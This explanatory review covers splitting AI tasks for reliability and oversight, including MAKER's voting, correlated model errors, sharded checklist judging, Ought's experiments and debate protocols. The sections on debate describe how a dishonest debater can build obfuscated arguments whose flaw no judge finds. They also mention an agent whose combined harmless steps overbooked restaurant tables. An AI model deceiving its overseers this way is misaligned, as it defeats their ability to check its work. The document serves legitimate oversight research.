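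The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it is short, and a program confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. The statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for unusual groups that Mathlib does not yet contain. That is about one line in 7,700 of the whole proof, so the split leaves people far less to read. But in November 2026 the mathematician who writes the blog had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

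The blogger thinks the best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's agents proved the statement. If a definition left out a group that belongs on the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. This argument is weaker against the opposite mistake, because a definition that accidentally let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

The person who checks also needs a powerful enough computer. When the blogger tried to run Lean on Anthropic's 13 million lines, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

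*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* is Axiom's version of a 7,500-page reference work on geometry. Lean has checked every proof in the library, but Axiom keeps the code that a person has compared with the original text separate from code by AI agents that is still waiting for that review.

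## How errors in the pieces affect the final result

The more pieces a task has, the more chances there are for one of them to be wrong. If the whole answer is right only when every piece is right, and each of N pieces is independently right with probability p, then

P(whole answer right) = pᴺ

If each of 200 pieces independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the chance falls below one half at 69 pieces. For a 95% chance of getting all 200 right, each piece has to be right about 99.97% of the time.

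This product rule is only a baseline, because errors in different pieces can have a common cause. Suppose 200 workers share one brief, the brief is wrong 1% of the time, and the workers make no other mistakes. Each piece is still right 99% of the time, but the pieces now fail together, so the whole answer is right 99% of the time instead of 13%.

### When one error is enough

The product rule suits tasks in which a single error ruins the result. In a running balance, one wrong transaction makes every later balance wrong. In other tasks, one error has little effect on the result. If 200 workers each rate one chapter of a book from 1 to 10, a rating that is five points too high raises the average by only 0.025. Summarising a book is somewhere in between. A false detail in a leaf summary may never reach the final text, although OpenAI's whole-book summaries scored lower than the model's work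 on single tasks.

False alarms accumulate in the same way when people check an argument step by step. Under Ought's rule, one doubted step was enough to reject a claim. Judges who wrongly reject 1% of sound steps would then reject 87% of sound arguments with 200 steps. With a more lenient rule, they would accept more of the sound arguments but also some with a false step.

The effect of an error also depends on whether anyone can find and undo it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long tasks fail mainly because agents don't notice and reverse their first error, and less because they make errors often. An agent can test and fix a faulty program it has written, but it can't recover a file after deleting the only copy.

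In a Lean proof, the checker rejects a wrong piece and the agent tries again, so an agent that succeeds half the time needs only two attempts per piece on average. Most tasks have no such checker. One substitute is to have a model do each piece several times and compare the answers.

### Voting on each step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that splits a task into single steps. A model answers each step in several separate calls, and MAKER accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other.

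To see how well this works, suppose each vote goes to the right answer with probability p and otherwise to one particular wrong answer. With k = 2, the right answer might win with the votes right, wrong, right, right. The probability of that sequence is p³(1 − p). If you swap every vote, the wrong answer wins, with probability p(1 − p)³. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))² times as likely as its opposite. Every winning sequence has an opposite, and because the winner always finishes exactly k votes ahead, the ratio is always (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. These are the odds in favour of the right answer, so

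P(right answer wins the step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For example, a worker that is right 90% of the time has 9 to 1 odds of voting correctly. If an answer must lead by two votes to win, the odds rise to 81 to 1, so the right answer wins 98.8% of the time.

If the task has s steps and each worker does m of them, there are s/m votes to win, and

P(whole task right) = [1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)]^(s/m)

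Here are the results for a task of 1,048,575 steps, with one step per worker and p = 0.999:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of losing a step | Expected number of lost steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | close to 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a lost step about 1,000 times rarer, so a task 1,000 times as long needs a lead of only one more vote. In other words, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a target probability t of a perfect run, it is

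k = ln(t^(−m/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

For a 95% chance of completing a million steps without an error, a worker that is right 99.9% of the time needs a lead of 3, and one that is right 90% of the time needs a lead of 8. If the worker is right 50% of the time or less, no lead is large enough.

### Why larger pieces cost more

If c is the cost of having a model work out one step once, the expected cost of the whole task is approximately

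c × s × k / (pᵐ⁻¹ × (2p − 1))

With one step per worker, the computation needed grows slightly faster than the number of steps in the task. But it grows exponentially with m, the number of steps per worker, because two answers count as the same only if they match on every step. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error that no other answer shares, and their votes then don't help select an answer. With a per-step accuracy of p = 0.999 and 10,000 steps per worker, about one answer in 22,000 is either fully right or a vote for the leading wrong answer.

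This is the paper's case for the smallest possible pieces. Its formulas, however, assume that only one wrong answer competes with the right one, which Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge favours larger pieces. Under that assumption, workers with 21 steps are about a third cheaper than workers with one, because k, the required lead, can drop from 3 to 2. But a worker with 21 steps can go wrong at any of them, and counting all of these wrong answers brings k back to 3.

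Some tasks are better split into pieces longer than a single step. In the simplest version of Anchan and Sen's handover model, which has no voting, an agent in a long task should do about √(2h/a) steps before handing over, where h is the loss at each handover and a is the amount each further step adds to the agent's failure rate. With their ledger values, this is between four and five steps. Single steps suit Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle, where h is close to zero.

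### A million moves without an error

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier tests, single models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

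In MAKER, each worker gets the positions of the disks, the previous move and a rule for the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the worker moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The worker returns one move and the new positions, which are all the next worker needs.

The team first tested several models on a sample of steps. Small models made about as few errors per step as more expensive reasoning models, and the error rate did not rise with the number of disks. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and calculated that a lead of 3 would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run.

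MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but the filter still helped because errors tended to fall on the same steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Without the filter, both were wrong much more often.

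MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Three votes settled most of the steps, but step 10,241 was unusually hard and took 18 rounds. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the sample wrong answers for this step the model read one list backwards. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2, so it illegally put disk 13 on that peg. These wrong answers agreed on the move but recorded the new positions in two different ways, so MAKER counted them separately. When the team drew more votes afterwards, the right answer was still the most common and its lead kept growing.

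*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests why voting worked so well here. It had models write out long sequences of Hanoi moves and found that their loss of accuracy fitted a build-up of small random errors, not a failure to reason. A second attempt is unlikely to repeat a random error.

### What the experiment assumed

Meyerson and colleagues gave the workers both the steps and the strategy. They acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They used the puzzle to test whether models can follow a plan reliably, not whether they can find one.

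In a smaller experiment, the model also did the splitting. Some agents proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the results. Other agents voted on the proposals, the answers to the pieces and the combined answers. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is evidence that voting can improve the choice of a split, though only for a task with a well-known method and a single right answer.

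MAKER also has to recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for disk positions, but two good summaries of a chapter almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but those judgements would introduce more errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) instead splits tasks into units whose answers are easy to compare.

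The formula's most fragile assumption is that p, the chance that the model answers correctly, is the same for every step. A model might be right 99.9% of the time on most steps and only 40% of the time on a few. If the other 60% of votes on such a step go to one wrong answer, the right answer's chance of winning falls from 23% when the required lead is 3 votes to 2% when it is 10.

Suppose the most common answer is wrong on one step in 100,000. A task of 1,048,575 steps contains about ten such steps, and nearly all of them will fail if the lead is large enough. At a lead of 3, the other steps together would cause only about 0.001 failures, so almost all the risk comes from these ten.

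Testing a sample in advance would probably miss rare steps that the model gets wrong repeatedly. Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This rules out widespread repeated errors, but if one step in 100,000 is hard, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one.

Anchan and Sen prove a general version of this result. As the number of votes grows, the failure rate of a majority vote falls towards a limit equal to the share of cases in which the model is wrong more often than right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the same limit for committees whose members share training, methods or blind spots.

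### A puzzle with hard steps

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps when they tried the same kind of voting on another puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces stand on a line with one empty cell between them, and the two colours have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, far fewer than the million in the Hanoi experiment. These are the success rates of OpenAI's o4-mini model, which again received the strategy in advance:

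| n | Moves | One answer per step | Voting with a lead of 3 | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Most steps had an error rate near zero, but from n = 12 onward the model was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. The usual mistake was to leave out one piece when copying a long row of same-coloured pieces. In the Hanoi puzzle, every disk has its own number, and o4-mini's error rate did not exceed 8% on any step with up to 12 disks.

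Task length was not the main problem for GPT-5.2. With voting, it solved the puzzle 96% of the time at n = 16 but never at n = 15, where the majority answer was wrong on at least one step.

The lookahead method gives the model more context on steps where its answers differ. The model first answers a step several times, and the system accepts the answer if it is unanimous. Otherwise, the model works out the next eight steps, starting both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system takes a vote among these longer answers on the disputed step. Starting earlier can make a hard step easy. For example, GPT-5.2 got one step right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two steps earlier.

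This method uses more tokens and gives the workers larger tasks. At n = 13, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. The method also misses a hard step if the first answers are all wrong in the same way. This happened so often for GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first answers to 70 to make a unanimous mistake less likely.

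### Whether different models make different mistakes

Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny steps make AI easier to oversee, because each worker sees little and separate workers would find it hard to collude. But all the workers in their experiment ran the same model, so a bias in that model could affect all their votes even without collusion. One remedy is to use different models, and the Checkers results offer some support for this, since the hard steps varied a good deal from model to model.

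Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the team measured how much more they agreed than independent models of the same accuracy would. When both models were wrong, the team counted this as agreement only to the extent that the models favoured the same wrong option. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend. In one case, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

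Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. If n voters have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 voters. However many more models like these anyone added, the total could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People also disagree about some of these sentences, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

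Adding weaker models to a vote can make it less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Recent models also fail together on mathematics problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A vote can only pick an answer that some model gave, so no vote could score above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2.3% of the problems. With only 17 cases, the true rate is uncertain, but even the low end of its 95% interval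 (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. For two checkers with error rates e₁ and e₂ on false claims, and a correlation r between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of open models by reading their verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depends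 on each model's error rate as well as the correlation, so a more independent checker may be no improvement if it makes more mistakes.

When no voter has the right answer, the system needs another way to find it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took majority votes over 16 responses to each of 150 competition mathematics questions. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result, and adding another model was not clearly better than using the more accurate model alone. Writing and running a program corrected more wrong answers than it introduced at every level of agreement they tested.

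## Whether checking the pieces amounts to checking the whole

Decomposition helps with oversight only if a supervisor can turn many small verdicts into one large one: every piece was judged sound, so the whole is sound. This doesn't follow automatically, even if no judge makes a mistake about the piece in front of them. It needs three further conditions:

- Complete coverage: the judges' questions together cover everything that could make the whole answer wrong.
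- Local visibility: a judge who has only the input for one piece can see any flaw in it.
- Sound combination: the whole answer really does follow from the pieces.

Suppose an AI agent writes a 20-step plan for moving a hospital's records to a new computer system, and a different person judges each step. Coverage fails if nobody is asked to check who will be able to read the records afterwards. Local visibility fails if step 12 deletes the old files and its judge can't tell whether an earlier step copied them all. Combination fails if each step takes the records offline for an acceptable time but the whole plan takes them offline for too long. For mathematical proofs, the proof checker Lean guarantees that valid steps combine into a valid proof, but for most other work a person or a model has to judge whether the pieces combine correctly.

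### Dividing a long checklist among judges

Coverage is easiest to achieve when experts have written a checklist in advance. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, studied how well a model applies a long checklist. Their main test used AI systems' attempts to reproduce published research. Experts had graded these attempts against detailed criteria, and the study measured how closely the model's grades agreed with theirs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

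For one attempt with 116 criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 had an agreement score of 0.604 when it judged all of them in a single call. With a larger budget and an instruction to work through the criteria one at a time, it scored 0.598. When separate calls each judged some of the criteria with the full evidence, it scored 0.789. The budgets were not equal, because the single call could write at most 8,000 tokens while each separate call could write up to 1,500. But a larger budget by itself changed agreement by at most 0.04, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the gap.

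With Claude Sonnet 4.6, checking criteria in groups of 32 scored 0.86, compared with 0.73 for checking them one at a time. Grouping also used about 1/23 as many input tokens, because it needs fewer calls and each call includes the whole submission.

A more structured single call worked well for short lists of criteria. Akinwande and colleagues had Opus 4.8 fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each criterion. This scored only 0.019 lower than dividing the criteria when there were 16, but 0.173 lower when there were 116.

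They explain these results with a simple model of a judge's capacity. The chance that a call catches a flaw is

ρ × g(b/n) × h(n)

where n is the number of criteria in the call and b is its budget. The factor g rises with the budget per criterion, and h falls once there are more criteria than the judge can handle. In a test on checking multiplications, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 16 tokens per item, and its agreement fell from 0.645 with 8 items per call to 0.516 with 32. With 8 items per call, raising the budget to 128 tokens per item increased agreement to 0.839.

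The remaining factor, ρ, is the chance that the evidence could expose the flaw at all. Dividing the checklist does nothing to raise it.

Dividing also doesn't help when the judge can already handle the whole list. On 22 questions about possible bias in clinical trials, it raised the score of the weaker Haiku 4.5 from 0.340 to 0.416 but did not help Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Dividing made no difference on simple fact checks, or when a model read up to 64 separate code changes at once. On the multiplications, a single call with a larger budget and an instruction to work step by step was right every time. On 13 legal tasks, the gain for Opus 4.8 was small, from 0.612 to 0.655.

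These experiments leave out the hardest part of decomposition, because experts had written the checklists, every call had all the evidence, and combining the results meant only collecting the verdicts. Akinwande and colleagues also tried splitting the judgement itself. A model broke one criterion into two to four smaller checks, judged each against the evidence, and combined the answers without rereading the evidence. This helped a mid-sized model on one dataset whose criteria divided naturally, but lowered agreement in most of the other cases.

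Searching for a good split may work better than asking a model to write one on the spot. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into a program made of simple questions. The researchers found their splits using the small model GPT-5.4 nano, then gave the same splits to five other models. Average accuracy rose by about 0.11 on three tasks and 0.33 on a fourth, compared with judging each case in one go. The five models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the split may have partly substituted for reasoning.

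### Judging an argument one step at a time

In Ought's 2020 experiment with film reviews, no judge had all the evidence. For each of 49 reviews, the judges rated three versions of the argument: the claim alone, the claim with quotations, and the claim with subclaims that each had their own quotations. A typical question was how likely the main claim would be if all the subclaims were true. The longest versions had 207 steps in total, about four per argument. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, and at least four people rated each step.

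Subclaims did not clearly help. With quotations alone and the best cut-offs, the judges accepted nine true claims and two false ones, only slightly worse than the ten true claims and one false one they accepted with subclaims. Ought could not tell whether the difference was real.

To study the mistakes, the team used a less favourable rule that passed a step if roughly three quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than false. Nine false claims passed under this rule. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing.

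One false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seems to fit, but the rest of the review makes clear that they are immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. The error was obvious to anyone who had read the review but very hard to see from the step alone. The second expert, whose job was to rebut the claim, could quote at most about 200 characters at a time, and no passage that short settled the matter.

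Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. Together these seem to support the claim, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The failure lay in how the subclaims were combined, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations, which can contradict a claim but can't easily show that evidence is missing.

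The same rule rejected 12 true claims. In six of these cases, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small argument. One review has a paragraph about a woman who puts up with a racist at work, a driver who blows smoke at the cars behind him, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The whole paragraph conveys that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence does. Ought expected larger arguments to help and suggested letting the second expert explain a rebuttal in words, but the experiment tested neither change.

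### Splits that help people find mistakes

A split can also make missing parts easier to notice. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests. The researchers rewrote each program as several smaller functions, each with its own subtask, and measured how much this helped people make the repairs.

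Their measure, which they call assistive value, adds up how good the program is at every moment of the repair:

η = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

Suppose a programmer has 60 minutes, and the program fails every test until it is fixed and then passes them all. A split that leads to a fix after 10 minutes scores 50, and one that leads to a fix after 50 minutes scores 10.

Wen and colleagues first had people repair versions of the same programs that were split in different ways, and explain what helped or hindered them. They then gave GPT-4 examples from these records so that it could criticise a proposed split, improve it and choose among several versions.

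The study involved 30 programmers and 177 hours of work. With help, experts fully repaired 90% of programs on 30 test problems, up from 56.7%. Non-experts went from 30% to 63.3%, slightly higher than experts managed without help. Non-experts also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs to pass 68% of their tests on average. Nearly all of the benefit came from the hard problems.

In one example, splitting a program put two special cases of a problem into separate functions, and people quickly noticed that a third was missing. The original program handled both cases in one long condition, where the gap was much harder to see.

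When people were asked which of two splits would help more, they were right 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, was right 62.5% of the time after seeing examples from the repair records. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) reports a similar result when a model solves the pieces. A splitter trained on what the solver could manage did better than one trained to copy reference subgoals, even though the copying splitter reproduced those subgoals two to three times as often.

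The programmers could see the whole program and run it on tests, so they could check how the functions worked together, which Ought's judges could not do. The study is good evidence that splitting an answer helps people inspect it, but it didn't test whether approving the pieces separately is enough.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In Ought's arguments, someone who had read the review could work out which step was wrong. In longer arguments, this may be impossible for everyone involved, including the AI that wrote them.

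The problem came up in work on debate, a method of scalable oversight that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides who wins. In recursive versions, one system splits its argument into subclaims, the other challenges one of them, and the process repeats on that subclaim. The judge ends up settling only one small question, such as which version of a software library is installed. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters follow a single path because a version of the argument that a person can judge may be far too long to write out, even if an AI can judge a short one.

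In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run between people to test the method. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, so it must have factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and no factor above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but if an honest debater could always tell which, they could factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range in the same way.

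Suppose the argument covers a million ranges. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so at most two of the million claims are false. Even if a judge could settle any single claim, 1,000 random checks would find a false one about 0.2% of the time. Otherwise, every claim the judge checked would be true, just as in an honest argument.

The dishonest debater can also make the same objection to the honest argument, saying that it must contain an error somewhere without saying where. In both cases the judge has a long argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably isn't. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and will almost always be correct if it is dishonest.

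Barnes and Christiano admit that this example is too easy, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring huge numbers. Their more worrying evidence comes from physics questions, such as whether a ball on a string speeds up. They believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, and saw no obvious way to distinguish them from honest ones.

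In their recipe, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim holds and that it supports the answer, then repeats the process many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the subclaims will almost certainly be false, and a debater who is allowed to assume something false can easily defend a false answer. The debater can do this without knowing which subclaims are false.

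Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument can be trusted either if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or if it is wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. If an argument fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are false, 30 random checks will find a false step in about 96% of the arguments that fail. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. For example, long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% sure of something, even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

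### Making the critic state probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to settle.

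Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each one a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it earns

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that 90% is too high also earns nothing on average. The prover can profit only if it knows more than the estimator about where the error is. If all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows this, the first bet earns 0.1 every time.

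The full protocol has a reward in every round, based on how far the estimator's probabilities have moved since the previous round, and later rounds count for more. An estimator that has been wrong from the start must either contradict itself or disagree with the human judge at the end, and an honest prover then earns more than it has lost.

The weakness is that an honest prover may earn very little. With 1,000 subclaims that all have to be true, the estimator can give each a 99.9% chance and still reject the true conclusion, by assuming that one subclaim is always false. It is then wrong by only 0.001 on each, so the prover has almost nothing to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

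P(the main answer is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ is a small number.

Their example is whether most studies support a drug. If 40 of 60 studies find that it works, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If the ten are chosen at random, each of the 40 has a one in four chance of being wrong, and ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 100, because the conclusion can be wrong every time even though each step is wrong only 1% of the time.

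The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates for the drug argument and a million for the chain.

The prover also has to know the right answer to every subclaim in its split. When both conditions hold, an honest prover can always earn a reward. When they don't, the estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from profiting on average, but it also rejects true conclusions that the prover can support only with unstable arguments. In such cases, the protocol cannot tell true conclusions from false ones, the distinction Barnes and Christiano were looking for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

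The guarantee has practical limits too. The proof allows the estimator's computation to grow with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for the estimator exists. Constructing it by the proof's method would require knowing the true answers, so ordinary training would have to find it some other way. Three new co-authors found an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem and corrected it in a July 2026 revision.

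In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models with this protocol. Small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters debated answers to questions about long reading passages. None of the models clearly learned to play either role. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the smallest prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim above them, and the estimator gave each one a probability close to 50%.

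Guan and Hou see a basic mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training, but their results don't rule out the more ordinary explanation that the models were too small for the task. They also kept the debates short and did not include arguments with hidden flaws, so the protocol's main purpose remains untested. The stability condition matters beyond this protocol because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe, relies on it.

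### Whether good parts make a good whole

Debate is used to judge whether an answer is correct. A supervisor may also want to know whether an AI's work is aligned, and the work as a whole can be harmful even when each part looks harmless. The agent that booked several restaurant tables for one group is a mild example.

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* gives a name to the assumption that such cases will be rare. The part-to-complete generalisation hypothesis is that if the solutions to the subtasks are aligned, the complete solution will be too. The paper proposes a training method that depends on it:

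1. A planner, which may be more capable than any person, splits a hard task into subtasks.
2. An AI of roughly human ability solves each subtask and rates how well the solution fits human values.
3. The planner combines the solutions.
4. A program checks whether the combined solution is correct.
5. The planner's reward is the score for correctness plus the ratings of the parts.

No one rates whether the combined solution is aligned. The hope is that the planner will learn from the ratings what people care about and apply it when combining the parts. The paper compares this with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained by a weaker one learns more of what was intended than the weaker model could teach directly. This is only an analogy, and the reward does not directly discourage a harmful combination that the program accepts as correct.

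The paper suggests three ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold. One is to limit how the planner may combine parts. In the restaurant example, a ban on loops inside loops would have prevented the extra bookings. Another is to have the planner write a summary of the whole solution for the human-level AI to judge, although the AI might miss details the summary leaves out.

The third suggestion is to avoid making subtasks too simple, because the difficult reasoning then moves into the combining step, where nobody rates it. This conflicts with Meyerson and colleagues' argument for the smallest possible steps. Their puzzle had a fixed rule for combining the moves, so small steps left no hidden reasoning in the combination, but a planner that chooses how to combine the parts has no such rule.

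The paper proposes testing the hypothesis by giving a model tasks that only experts can judge as a whole. Non-experts would rate the parts during training, and experts would then judge the complete solutions. The research group's project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, still presents the hypothesis as a central question. It lists the original paper and a talk, but no test results.

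The closest recent work, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), measures correctness rather than harm. It examines systems in which a model delegates parts of a task to further calls, and tests whether those calls still give correct answers when the overall task is longer than those used in training. An experiment on part-to-complete generalisation would also need to rate the combined result for harm, including harm that appears in none of the separate answers.

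## Whether hard problems can be split this way at all

Most of the tasks in these experiments had a known way to split them. Novels divide into passages, checklists into criteria, and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into moves that follow a fixed rule. Nobody knows a similar way to split the task of judging an economic policy or a year of AI research, and it is unclear whether people or models could find one.

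### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought's factored cognition hypothesis is that people can do complex thinking by splitting it recursively into self-contained subtasks, each easier than the original. A testable version must specify which tasks it covers and how much each worker can do. One such version is that, for every task in a class T, workers can together produce an answer as good as an expert's, even if each has at most 15 minutes and sees only their own subtask and the answers to any subtasks they write. The workers must also work out how to split the task.

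Whether the hypothesis is true depends on which tasks T has to contain. If T only has to contain some tasks, the hypothesis is certainly true, because long multiplication splits well. Oversight requires the much stronger claim that every task a supervisor has to judge can be split, including every subtask that splitting produces.

Ought observed in 2018 that its trees of questions could run any computer program, but somebody has to find the program first. Ought concluded that if its trees failed on a problem, it would be because people working in short sessions could not come up with the right program. The proof by Yang and colleagues about recursion of unlimited depth doesn't settle whether hard problems can be split this way, for the same reason.

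Ought expected particular difficulty with problems that people normally learn to solve over a long time, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has picked up concepts and habits from solving many easier exercises. A worker who has 15 minutes and has never seen the book lacks that background, so other workers would have to put it into writing, and Ought was unsure how they could.

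### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ben Goldhaber, Owain Evans and the Ought team tried an early version of the idea on people between September and November 2018. Programmers took ten-minute turns working on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. A simple one is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem, and each later player took over a shared document of notes and the code written so far. The relay ended when someone got the right answer, which the website could confirm.

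The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The longest relay had 41 players and probably failed because of one wrong line of code. The bug was still there when the last player finished, since ten minutes was too short to search a program of that size. In three attempts at one problem, though, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another problem, the final answer was off by only 0.00000001.

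Solving four of 40 problems was a reasonable result given how little time the relay had for each one. The 48 hours allowed 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem, so each problem got 72 minutes of work on average. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the organisers had expected the relay to be much slower than that.

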